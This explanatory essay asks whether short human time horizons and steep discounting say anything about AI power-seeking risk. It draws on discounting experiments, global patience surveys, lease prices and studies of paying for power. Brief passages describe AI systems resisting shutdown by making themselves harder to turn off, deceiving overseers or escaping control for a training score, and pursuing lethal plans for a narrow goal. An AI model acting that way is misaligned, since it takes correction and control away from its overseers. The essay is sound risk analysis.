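# Human time horizons as evidence about the goals and dangers of AI systems

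## What a goal horizon is and why human behaviour is used as evidence

An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. People's horizons are mostly short. They plan for the rent, a child's schooling or a pension, but rarely for anything a century away, and many will take a small reward today over a much larger one next year. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this as evidence for opposite conclusions. Some expect AI systems to have similarly short horizons and therefore to be less dangerous. Others argue that a short horizon gives no protection, because people with short horizons have still done harm to one another.

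The question arises because the classic argument for AI risk seems to be about a different kind of agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the core of that argument in 2012, in a passage that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats as the leading statement. Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is instrumental power-seeking, which means seeking power because it helps with some other aim. In the extreme case, an AI system takes so much power that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

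Bostrom's statement doesn't mention time, but an agent's time horizon affects how much power is worth seeking, because power is slow to gather and its benefits tend to come late. An agent gains nothing from power that it would acquire only after the period it cares about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" means that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay in operation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, accept this but add that survival is useful to the robot only until the errand is done. They worry about agents whose goals have long timeframes and large scales.

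The mathematical version of the argument also depends partly on how much an agent values the future. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most goals in a technical sense of "most", an agent does better by keeping its options open. As Thorstad recounts, that theorem holds however little the agent values the future. Their further conjecture, that such agents will accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment, is about agents that barely discount the future.

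In the most frightening form of the argument, the agent cares about the far future. Humans, the only general intelligences known before AI, mostly do not, yet they still seek power, and some have done enormous damage with it.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

A chess player who wants only to win the timed game in front of her has a goal horizon of perhaps an hour. Grace (2022) uses this example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and points out that the player should not spend her time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. The resources might well improve her chess, but they would arrive after the only game she cares about. The idea is a little less clear for software, since an aim with a deadline needs a clock, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that an AI system could stop and restart its own clock.

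Task length is how long a piece of work takes. A mason who spends ten years on one wall of a cathedral, but cares only about his wages on Friday, has a task length of ten years and a goal horizon of a week. An agent can do very long tasks without caring about anything that happens after they end.

Goal horizon and task length are especially easy to confuse in AI because the field's best-known measure of task length is called a "time horizon". The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then uses each AI agent's successes and failures on the tasks to fit a curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes with the time humans need. An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if the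 curve gives it an even chance of success on tasks that take humans two hours.

In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace half the time. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the figure does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

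The scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By this measure, AI systems have improved a lot. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A news report on them, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), says that frontier models can now complete tasks that take a human expert about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results don't show that AI systems care about outcomes a week away, or that they will soon care about outcomes a month away. A model that can complete a long task may care about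 the larger project it belongs to only as much as a human worker would, or less.

However, training on long tasks may well produce longer-term goals. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which means scoring attempts and strengthening whatever led to high scores. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word "episode" for the stretch of time over which training actively pushes a model to do well. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that. Training on week-long tasks does not by itself require such a goal, because a model could care only about its score at the end of the week. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that training on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce longer-term objectives by default. A model that cares only about the episode also has more opportunity to misbehave if the episode is long. Carlsmith allows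 that such a model might deceive its overseers, or even try to escape their control, for the sake of its score.

The breadth of an aim, meaning how much of the world it covers, is another separate property. A woman who plants an oak for her grandchildren has a long goal horizon but a narrow aim, since she only wants to change one garden. If her neighbour cannot sleep and wants the whole city silent tonight, that aim is broad even though its horizon is only eight hours. The neighbour has more reason to do something dangerous, such as shutting down the city's power station.

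Much of the AI literature doesn't distinguish a goal's breadth from its time horizon. Ngo and colleagues call a goal "broadly-scoped" if it reaches far ahead in time, covers much of the world, or applies to many kinds of task or to unprecedented situations. They think such goals drive much of human behaviour. Their example is approval, which people evolved to seek from those around them and which some now seek from strangers across the world or from later generations. Seeking approval from distant strangers broadens the goal without lengthening its time horizon, whereas seeking it from later generations does lengthen it.

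The difference matters for safety, because a system with a broad aim can do harm quickly. Russell imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, so that it can run all the medical trials at once. The system's horizon is very short, and the plan is lethal because of the hurry. Thorstad, who quotes the story, doubts that a modern language model would behave like this. He put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the means to act. But if the model is safe here, it is because it rejects such plans on moral grounds, since a short horizon would not prevent the harm.

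People also have limited reasoning. They miss opportunities, estimate badly and want conflicting things. Here, a bounded agent means one whose aims are limited in time and scope and whose reasoning is limited too. In one sense every agent has limited reasoning. Grace notes that perfectly maximising any goal is computationally intractable, so anything physical that pursues goals is at best what she calls a pseudo-agent. She pictures a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thinks humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but are far enough "to be alarming".

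### Two ways of discounting

A goal horizon is usually gradual. Most people care somewhat about next year and somewhat less about the year after. Economists and psychologists call this discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* compares their two standard formulas for it.

Exponential discounting: V = A × e^(−kD)

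Hyperbolic discounting: V = A / (1 + kD)

In both formulas, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is its value to the person now. The discount rate, k, is higher for less patient people. If D is measured in days, k is a rate per day.

Take k = 0.013 and a promise of 100 dollars in 180 days. In the hyperbolic formula kD is 0.013 × 180 = 2.34, so V is 100 / 3.34, or about 30 dollars. Someone with this discount rate would give up the promise for anything over 30 dollars in cash. The same k gives very different results in the two formulas as the delay grows:

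| Delay before receiving 100 dollars | Hyperbolic value now | Exponential value now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 43.48 | 27.25 |
| 180 days | 29.94 | 9.63 |
| 1 year | 17.41 | 0.87 |
| 10 years | 2.06 | practically nothing |

For an exponential discounter, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every day of delay, about 1.3%. For a hyperbolic discounter, the daily loss starts at that rate and then falls. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the proportional loss at delay D as k / (1 + kD), which here is about 0.4% a day at 180 days and 0.2% a day at a year.

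This slowing can reverse a person's preference between two payments when both are delayed by the same amount. If our hyperbolic discounter can have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in 100 days, she takes the 50, because the later sum is worth 43.48 to her. If both payments move back by a year, she chooses between 50 dollars in 365 days, worth 50 / 5.745, or 8.70, and 100 dollars in 465 days, worth 100 / 7.045, or 14.19. She now prefers to wait for the 100, although the gap between the payments is still 100 days.

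She won't stick to her plan to wait. *It will be worth it, in the end* explains that the preference flips back once the smaller reward is close. With these numbers, the switch comes about 23 days before the first payment. She intends to wait for eleven months, and then she takes the 50. The psychiatrist George Ainslie first demonstrated this kind of reversal in experiments with pigeons.

An exponential discounter never reverses his preference like this. With the same k, the 100 dollars is worth 55% as much to him as the 50, whether the choice is for today or for next year, because a common delay shrinks both sums by the same factor. The exponential formula can produce a reversal only if the two rewards have different values of k.

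A person can be very impatient without being inconsistent, or quite patient and still have preferences that reverse over time. In an AI system, impatience makes distant power less attractive, while inconsistency makes a long plan hard to finish because the system may abandon it when a smaller prize comes within reach.

In the bottom row of the table, a hyperbolic discounter at this discount rate values a million dollars in ten years at more than 20,000 dollars today, which is enough to justify a good deal of effort. An exponential discounter would make almost no effort for the same prize. So someone who discounts steeply over weeks and months can still care about a large enough prize a decade away, and a ruler's throne might be such a prize.

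### What people infer from human horizons

One reassuring argument is that language models will probably end up with something like human time horizons, which would give them little reason to seize control of the world. Developers make the models out of human writing and sell them for human purposes, and humans seldom have goals that reach a hundred years ahead, so there is little demand for machines with such goals. Grace put forward a version of this argument in August 2022, and Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied within two months in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which otherwise raises concerns about AI, gives the argument some support by suggesting that agents with short horizons are more likely to give up a kind of power once they are done with it.

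The worrying inference also starts from the fact that humans have short horizons and discount the future steeply. They have still fought for thrones and ruined whole populations for aims that reached only a few years ahead. If humans can do that, an agent with a short horizon and greater abilities could do at least as much, even if it did not care about the distant future.

The value of human behaviour as evidence depends largely on why most people are restrained. Thorstad observes that nearly everyone wants some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He does not attribute this to short horizons. He writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Most people also lack the means to dominate anyone. If scruples and lack of power are the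 main restraints on people, a human horizon would be little reassurance about a powerful AI system without scruples.

This leaves three questions that evidence can bear on:

1. Are human goal horizons really short? Both inferences assume so, but choices between sums of money may be a poor guide to what people will do for their children, their country or their god.
2. Does a short horizon limit the harm an agent does? The reassuring inference needs it to. Cases in which people did vast damage for near-term ends count against it, though some of those people may have had longer aims than they seem to.
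3. Do AI models inherit human horizons? The reassuring inference fails if they do not. The worrying one hardly depends on the answer, because a model with a longer horizon than ours would have more reason to seek power.

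## How far ahead people plan and how steeply they discount

The claim that people have short horizons rests largely on experiments in which they choose between sums of money. A common test is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. One item offers $69 now or $85 in 91 days.

Each item corresponds to a particular discount rate, the value of k at which a person would find the two sums equally attractive. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a page of documentation for clinical testing software, derives it from the hyperbolic formula:

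k = (later sum − sum now) / (sum now × delay in days)

Someone indifferent between the two options in the item above has a k of 16 / (69 × 91), or about 0.0025 per day. Someone who takes the 69 dollars has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one.

The items come in nine groups of three, and the items in a group have nearly the same k. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study of blood sugar and patience, lists a group with a k of 0.006. In its three items, a person can wait 53 days to get 25 dollars instead of 19, 62 days to get 55 instead of 40, or 61 days to get 75 instead of 55. The items range from a choice between 54 dollars today and 55 in 117 days, where only someone with a k below 0.00016 would wait, to a choice between 11 dollars today and 30 in a week, where nearly everyone should wait. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition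 bias of the facial emotion recognition* used both of these items in a shortened version for endoscopy patients who had been under anaesthetic.

Researchers score the answers by finding where a person switches from taking the cash now to waiting. If she takes the cash on every item with a k up to 0.0025 and waits on every item from 0.006 upwards, her own k lies between the two, and the scorer uses their geometric mean, about 0.004. Real answers are less consistent, so the scorer picks the k that fits the most answers. Someone who waits every time gets the lowest k on the list. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, which is about 17 years for a k of 0.00016. A person who plans for her pension and one who plans for the year 3000 would both get this lowest score, so the test can't distinguish them.

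The 27-item version comes from Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. They gave it to 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 people of similar age who did not use drugs. The delays ran from a week to six months, and each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving their choice on one randomly selected item. The heroin patients' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which compares language models with these participants, reports the rates as 0.025 for the patients and 0.013 for the controls. At those rates, delayed money loses half its value after 40 days for the patients and 77 days for the controls.

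The scores are related to how people live. In Kirby's study, they rose with scores on impulsiveness questionnaires. *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, a meta-analysis, pooled 57 comparisons between people with addictive behaviour and controls, and found that those with addictive behaviour discounted more steeply by a little over half a standard deviation. These correlations don't establish the cause. Impatient people may be more likely to take up heroin, heroin may make people impatient, or addicts may discount steeply simply because they are short of money.

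### Patience around the world

Kirby's controls were 60 people. For a claim about humans in general, the best evidence comes from two very large surveys.

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries questions about money. In the United States the first choice was 500 dollars now or 550 in twelve months, and elsewhere the sums were local ones of about a tenth of average monthly household income. The later sum rose to 600 dollars and then 750 for people who took the money now, and fell to 510 and then 505 for people who chose to wait. Further questions covered larger sums, payments instead of gains, and delays that began a year later. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0, for someone who always took the patient option, to 19, for someone who never did.

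People in every country showed some discounting. National average scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, with an overall mean of 10.3. But differences between countries never accounted for more than 20% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was among people in the same country.

People were less patient on average in countries with more inequality, and much less patient where inflation was extreme. The inflation result may have little to do with character. If prices rise by half in a year, 550 pesos in twelve months will buy what 367 buy today. Even the best offer, 750, would buy only as much as the 500 offered now, so a perfectly patient person would have no reason to wait.

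Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* by telling people to assume no inflation. Their Global Preference Survey used nationally representative samples from 76 countries, 80,000 people in all, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues recruited mostly online and reached younger and better educated people. Interviewers offered each person five choices between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. Each answer determined the next offer, so the five questions narrowed down the smallest sum for which the person would wait. Interviewers also asked people to rate their own willingness to give something up today for a greater benefit later. The patience score weights the choices at 71% and the self-rating at 29%.

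People in the United States, Canada and Australia scored 0.73 standard deviations above the world average for patience, and Western Europeans scored 0.49 above it. South Americans scored 0.21 below and sub-Saharan Africans 0.16 below. Again, most of the variation was within countries, and differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of it. Some of the variation within countries must be noise, because people answer such questions a little differently from one day to the next. Even so, Falk and colleagues are confident that differences between countries account for no more than half of the true variation.

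In richer countries, middle-aged people are the most patient, while in poorer countries patience falls steadily with age. In almost every country, people who rate themselves as good at maths are more patient, but the link is weak. Going from the bottom of the 11-point maths scale to the top adds less than a third of a standard deviation to patience.

Both surveys are evidence against treating Kirby's figure of 0.013 as a general measure of human patience. Someone with that k would want about 2,870 dollars in a year to give up 500 today, and would refuse 550. Yet when Ruggeri and colleagues tested their questions on 360 people in the United States, Australia and Canada, the participants split almost evenly between a month's income now and 10% more in a year. People are more patient about large sums than small ones, so a k that fits a choice about 25 dollars next month can be badly wrong for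 a choice about a month's pay.

### What choices about money leave out

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection to all these tests in *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of the economics literature. They argue that choices about money depend on several things besides how much a person cares about the future.

In theory, people's choices between money now and money later depend on the interest rate they can get and hardly at all on their patience. Suppose a woman can save or borrow at 8%. If she is offered 100 dollars today or 105 in a year, she should take the 100 even if she wants the money for her old age, because she can save it and have 108 in a year. If the later sum is 110, she should wait even if she badly wants a holiday now, because she can borrow 100 today, repay 108 in a year and have 2 dollars left.

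Most people do not calculate this carefully, and many ask for far more than bank interest before they will wait. But people often don't spend the money on the day it arrives, as the usual interpretation of the tests assumes they do. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which participants could have a cheque immediately or a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it.

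People also demand more for waiting when they are short of cash. Someone who cannot pay this Friday's rent will take a smaller sum now over a larger one later, however much she cares about next year. Krupka and Stephens followed 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974 and found that they demanded less for waiting when their finances improved. The return that people demanded rose by 35 percentage points over that period, more likely because of inflation and tighter household budgets than a sudden collapse in patience.

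People may also doubt that the later payment will arrive. Researchers try to make a payment in six months as reliable as one today, but a participant who suspects the researchers will lose her address has a good reason to take the money today. Such doubts could matter a lot in comparisons between countries. Ruggeri and colleagues cite earlier research that found both less trust in institutions and steeper discounting in poorer countries.

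All of these make people seem more impatient than they are. But some evidence points the other way. People discount food, drink and other things they consume directly more steeply than money. In one American study, people receiving food stamps ate 10 to 15% fewer calories at the end of the month than at the start, even though they had good reason to spread the food out and the end of the month was only weeks away.

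The tests also predict behaviour poorly. According to Cohen and colleagues, measures of patience nearly always explain less than 5% of the variation in people's real decisions about the future. A person's k is therefore a weak guide to whether she will save for thirty years, and an even weaker guide to whether she has an ambition she would wait that long to achieve.

### Pensions, wills and very long leases

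People's savings suggest much longer horizons than the questionnaires do. Many households build up pension funds and pay off homes over decades. The same households often carry high-interest credit card debt, which suggests they are unwilling to wait even a month to spend.

Economists have tried to account for both with a single formula. Laibson, Maxted, Repetto and Tobacman, in work that Cohen and colleagues summarise, fitted a model to data on what households own and owe. They estimated that people give anything in the future half the weight of the present, and beyond that discount by only about 4% a year. Satisfaction thirty years away then keeps about 15% of its weight, compared with 0.7% under the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.013. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is about satisfaction and the other about money, but the gap is large enough to matter. People who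 discount as the model estimates struggle to save this month's pay but still care a good deal about their old age. Pensions and houses help them save because they are hard to spend on impulse.

People who write wills are planning for what happens after they die. A parent who leaves a house to her children cares about some things she will not live to see. The size of an estate is weaker evidence of such concern, because people don't know when they will die. A man who saved only to support himself until 95 will leave a lot of money if he dies at 75.

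There is hardly any evidence of how people discount benefits a century away, because so few things that they buy and sell last that long and then expire. The United States government has recommended that its agencies try rates anywhere from 1% to 7% when a policy affects later generations. A benefit of a million dollars in a hundred years is worth about 370,000 dollars today at 1%, and about 1,150 dollars at 7%.

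*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) uses housing prices in Britain and Singapore to estimate how much people value the distant future. Buyers there can own a home forever, as a freehold, or for a fixed term, as a leasehold. Leases often last 99 or 999 years and are paid for almost entirely at the start. When a lease runs out, the home goes back to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold flat and an otherwise identical one with a hundred years left on its lease is therefore what buyers will pay today to own the flat after those hundred years.

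Giglio and colleagues studied sales records from England and Wales for 2004 to 2013 and from Singapore for 1995 to 2013. They found that leases with about 100 years left sold for 10 to 15% less than freeholds. The gap was 5 to 8% for leases of 125 to 150 years and disappeared for leases of more than 700 years.

To turn a price gap into a discount rate, they begin with a simple model in which rents grow at a steady rate g and buyers discount them at a steady rate r. The share of a freehold's value that comes from the years after a lease of T years is then:

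share = e^(−(r − g)T)

If a 100-year lease sells for 12.5% less than a freehold, r − g is about 2.1% a year. Rents grow by about 0.5% a year after inflation (g), so the discount rate r is about 2.6%. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount benefits more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. Housing as a whole has returned 7 to 9% a year, but if buyers discounted the distant future at even 6.5%, a 100-year lease should cost at most 1% less than a freehold.

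Leasehold flats rent for as much as comparable freehold ones, so tenants do not consider them worse. If buyers disliked leases as such, because of restrictions in the contract or the thought of having a landlord, 999-year leases would also sell for less than freeholds, but they do not. Giglio and colleagues also found that the two kinds of property took about as long to sell and went to similar buyers.

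It is less clear what the prices show about any one person's horizon. A buyer who doesn't care about the next century may still pay more for a longer lease because she plans to sell in ten years and expects the next buyer to pay more for it too, for the same reason. In this way, a chain of people who each look a decade ahead can put a price on something a hundred years off. Resale doesn't explain why the rate is so low, though. If each owner in the chain demanded 6.5% a year on the part of the price that pays for the distant future, that part would be almost nothing today. Giglio and colleagues think investors must discount the near future at high rates and the far future at low ones. The hyperbolic curve has the same general shape, but they attribute the pattern to the way markets price risk over long periods.

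### Why people discount at all

The simplest reason to prefer a reward now is that one may die before a later reward arrives. This risk matters a great deal over fifty years, but it cannot explain the questionnaire results. A healthy forty-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying within a year, whereas a person with a k of 0.013 discounts money by 1.3% for the first day of delay.

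People can also lose a future reward for reasons other than death. The person who promised it may go bankrupt or forget, or a rival may get it first. If the daily risk of losing the reward is constant and known, the chance that it will still be available falls exponentially with the delay, so a sensible person will discount exponentially.

Usually she doesn't know the risk, and that changes the shape of her discount curve. She might, for example, lend money to a stranger who is either reliable, with a 0.1% chance of vanishing on any given day, or unreliable, with a 2% chance. If she thinks the two equally likely, the average risk on the first day is 1.05%. If he is still around after 100 days, the probability that he is reliable has risen to about 87%, and the daily risk has fallen to about 0.35%. So the first hundred days of waiting should reduce the value of the loan much more than the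 next hundred.

Sozou showed in 1998 that this reasoning can produce the hyperbolic formula exactly. If a person's uncertainty about the daily risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, in which small risks are more likely than large ones, the chance that a reward is still there after D days is 1 / (1 + kD). Dasgupta and Maskin argued in 2005 that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can also make preferences reverse as the reward gets closer. Behaviour that looks like weakness of will could therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty.

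It is an elegant idea, but I would not expect it to cover the whole of Kirby's result.

If risk alone explained a k of 0.013, participants would have to believe that the researchers had about an even chance of defaulting within 77 days. A defender of the risk explanation could reply that people bring to the laboratory a habit that suits less trustworthy surroundings.

Lapses of self-control are the other main explanation. The clearest sign is that people pay, or give something up, to restrict their own later choices. In a study in the rural Philippines that Cohen and colleagues describe, a quarter of the participants put some of their savings into an account that restricted withdrawals, although it paid no more interest than an ordinary one. In an experiment by Beshears and others, participants put more money into locked accounts when the penalty for early withdrawal was higher. Someone responding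 only to risk would want to keep their money accessible. Cohen and colleagues caution that participants in the Beshears experiment were allocating a $100 windfall, and that people buy few products of this kind in real markets.

Someone who locks her savings away cares about having the money later and expects to be tempted to spend it sooner. If we judged her goal horizon by what she spends when she gives in, we would underestimate it.

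### Which of these causes an AI system would share

Much human impatience comes from pressures such as hunger and having to pay rent, which AI systems don't face. An AI system could still learn something like lapses of self-control from human writing, but such lapses are not inherent to machines.

Interest rates give any agent that can invest a reason to prefer money sooner. A system that cared only about the year 3000 might well take 100 dollars today over 105 next year, because it could invest the 100 dollars and earn more than 5 dollars by then. That choice would not be evidence of a short horizon.

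AI systems do not age, but their developers can shut them down, retrain them or replace them, so they too have a reason to prefer quick results to slow ones. A system that values only what happens while it is running would treat shutdown much as a selfish person treats death. For a system that values an outcome even after its own shutdown, the main concern would be that nobody else would finish the job. But either system's impatience lasts only as long as the risk does, and a system could reduce the risk by making itself harder to shut down. Impatience caused by the risk of shutdown is therefore much less reassuring than real indifference to the future.

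### Whether human horizons are short

People have short horizons for small sums, snacks and this month's spending, but often not for pensions, children and property. Prices in a market for 999-year leases can reflect a longer horizon than any of the traders has. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will have "human" horizons has to say which of these horizons they mean, because a discount rate of 1.3% a day leads to very different plans from one of 2.6% a year.

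The prediction also has to account for differences between people. Most of the variation in patience is between people in the same country, and an average hides those who will work towards something for thirty years. Such people may be rare, but a campaign for power needs only a few of them, and they can pay impatient people to help.

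## Why people seek power even when their aims are short-term

Impatient people help others gain power and also seek it themselves. Seeking it themselves is puzzling if power takes a long time to gain and its benefits come late. There are at least four explanations, and they have different implications for AI.

Power can pay off quickly. Suppose a shop assistant becomes a supervisor and earns an extra 100 dollars a month. If she discounts future money as steeply as the control group in Kirby's study did, with a k of 0.013 per day, the first year's extra 1,200 dollars is worth about 407 dollars to her today. More than 40% of that value comes from the first three months, so she has a good reason to want the job even if she only cares about the next few months.

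People can also gain power in steps, each of which brings an early reward. Someone this impatient is unlikely to spend ten years working towards a single distant reward. But the supervisor might become a deputy manager to earn more next month, and later a manager and then a regional director for the same reason. She could end up with as much power as someone who had planned the whole career.

Rivals can harm people who lack power. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), a review of research on social rank, points out that people of low rank are open to exploitation. Followers therefore sometimes try to narrow the gap between themselves and their leaders, and leaders try to preserve it. For example, a supervisor with no ambition may apply for the manager's job because the other candidate would make her life miserable.

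In these three explanations, people want power as a means to something else. The remaining possibility is that they want it for its own sake, which is called intrinsic power-seeking. *Who wants Power* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a 1938 passage in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell drew this distinction. Russell describes one politician who enters public life to get certain measures enacted, and another who wants personal success and adopts whatever programme is most likely to bring it. The first politician would have no reason to keep an office that was no longer useful, but someone who enjoys exercising power would keep it anyway. Because that enjoyment is immediate, steep discounting would hardly reduce the appeal of power.

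Outside the laboratory these motives are very hard to separate, because power is nearly always useful for something. Experimenters have tried to measure the intrinsic motive by creating situations where control has no practical value and seeing whether people will still pay for it.

### Paying to stay in control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as principal and agent. Each pair had a project to carry out, but the two preferred different versions of it. Whoever held the right to decide chose the version and how much costly effort to put in, which determined the chance of success. The principal held this right at first and stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand it over. At exactly that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

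The experimenters then turned each of the two options into a lottery with the same payoffs and probabilities but nothing to decide. They asked the principal how much each lottery was worth to her. If she had wanted control only for the money it brought, she should have valued the two lotteries equally.

On average, participants valued the lottery that matched giving up control about 17% more than the one that matched keeping it. A typical principal would therefore keep control of a project worth $10 to her even when handing it over would give her a prospect worth up to $11.70.

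This premium covers control over one's own earnings as well as power over other people. A principal who hands over the decision loses her say in what the agent earns and also lets the agent decide what she earns. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate the wish to affect someone else's payoff from the dislike of having one's own affected. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), found that people who place an intrinsic value on such rights also tend to prefer self-determination. Much of the 17% may therefore reflect a desire for autonomy, which does not necessarily involve wanting power over others.

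### Paying for power over a stranger

*Preferences for power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) tested whether people value power over others separately from their own independence. The participants were 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, in anonymous pairs. In each round, the decision-maker could leave both people with $12.30 or pay to set the other person's payoff anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Prices went up to $2 in steps of 25 cents, and in one round she received 25 cents for setting the payoff.

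About 64% of participants paid at least once. That alone doesn't show a taste for power, since a generous person might pay a dollar to give a stranger $16.30 and a spiteful one might pay a dollar to leave him with nothing. So in the second part, the researchers offered each participant her earlier choices again, this time as choices between fixed payments to both people. Someone who had paid a dollar to give the stranger nothing now chose between $11.30 for herself with nothing for him, and $12.30 for each of them. She should have given up the dollar again if she cared about the result, but she had no reason to if she had originally paid for the act of choosing.

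When the price had been above zero, participants reversed their choice 55% of the time. They reversed 72% of the allocations that had left the stranger with less than they had themselves. Much of what looked like spite in the first part was apparently a wish to decide, with little interest in how the decision affected the other person.

Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 participants who had a single clear price limit in each part. Of these, 27.5% paid for power alone and were willing to give up $1.08 on average, or about 9% of what they would otherwise have earned. Another 48% never paid. The paper also reports that 36% had some preference about power, which includes the 4% who disliked it and the roughly 32% who liked it, with or without a concern for the other person's earnings.

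The people who paid for power alone did not use it consistently. Only 41% of them gave the stranger the same amount in two rounds in which their own pay was the same. On average they gave the stranger $9.91, compared with $16.04 from participants who cared about the result.

To guard against the possibility that participants paid merely because they were bored and wanted a number to type, the researchers made everyone type something whether they paid or not. Further versions of the game provide better evidence against this explanation. When participants could set a donation to a charity instead of a stranger's pay, only 4% paid for power alone, though they had the same range of numbers to choose from. When paying meant that a computer would pick the stranger's payoff at random, only one person out of 47 (2%) paid. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an experiment in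 France and Japan, also found that people would not pay for a merely probabilistic influence over what others receive. People seem to be drawn to deciding directly what happens to another person.

People also seem to value power more when it gives them more discretion. In a version where participants could give at most $12.30, about as many people paid for power, but the most they would pay fell from an average of $1.08 to 60 cents.

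### A larger test in six countries

Undergraduates at one American university are a narrow basis for claims about people in general. Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 adults online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal, and used a different method.

The researchers first looked for two outcomes between which a participant had no preference. She chose repeatedly between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other an amount that changed each round, until the researchers found the amount that made her indifferent. One participant was indifferent between 2,000 points each and a split of 3,000 and 2,000.

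In the second step, the participant faced the same two outcomes for a new pair of strangers. She could choose the outcome herself or let another participant choose it, and the price of making the choice varied. Since she didn't mind which outcome the strangers got, she had no practical reason to pay.

The researchers could find an indifference point for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to make the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would give up money to avoid it. Those who wanted to choose would give up 8.2% of their 2,000 points on average, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 4.7%. Anyone whose indifference point was misjudged would have preferred one of the outcomes, and so would have had an ordinary reason to pay. But the average was only slightly lower among the 1,005 people who answered the first step with perfect consistency.

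This is good support for Pikulina and Tergiman's main finding because it comes from a different team, with a different design and a broader sample. Pikulina and Tergiman's lowest price was 25 cents, or 2% of the payoff, and they counted anyone who would pay less than that as not paying. Gomez-Martinez and Herz could detect willingness to pay as little as half a percent, so their higher percentage doesn't mean students are less interested in power than other adults. Their method was also better at detecting dislike of power, because the only compensation in the earlier game was 25 cents, and nearly everyone accepted it.

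People who would pay more for power put less weight on equality when they divided points between strangers. They also had somewhat more favourable views of rule by a strong leader or the army. So willingness to pay for power seems related to political attitudes outside the game, though this doesn't show that these people would seek office.

### Leaders who might lose their position

Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, ran five experiments on the threat of losing power to a rival, which neither of the previous experiments included. The researchers told some participants that they would lead a group, direct its work, evaluate its members and divide the payment as they saw fit. Some leaders had a secure position, while others heard that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, all the members had equal authority.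 The researchers also measured each participant's desire for dominance with a questionnaire, which included items such as "I would enjoy having authority over people".

Maner and Case describe an experiment in which a leader assigned roles for a group puzzle after the experimenter mentioned in passing that one group member was especially good at the task. The sensible choice was to make that person the director, who gave instructions, or the builder, who put the puzzle together. Leaders who had a strong desire for dominance and an insecure position tended to make the skilled member the timekeeper instead.

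In another experiment, when one member had to leave, these leaders sent the skilled member away and kept an incompetent one. In a third, they had clues that would help the group but kept most of the best ones to themselves.

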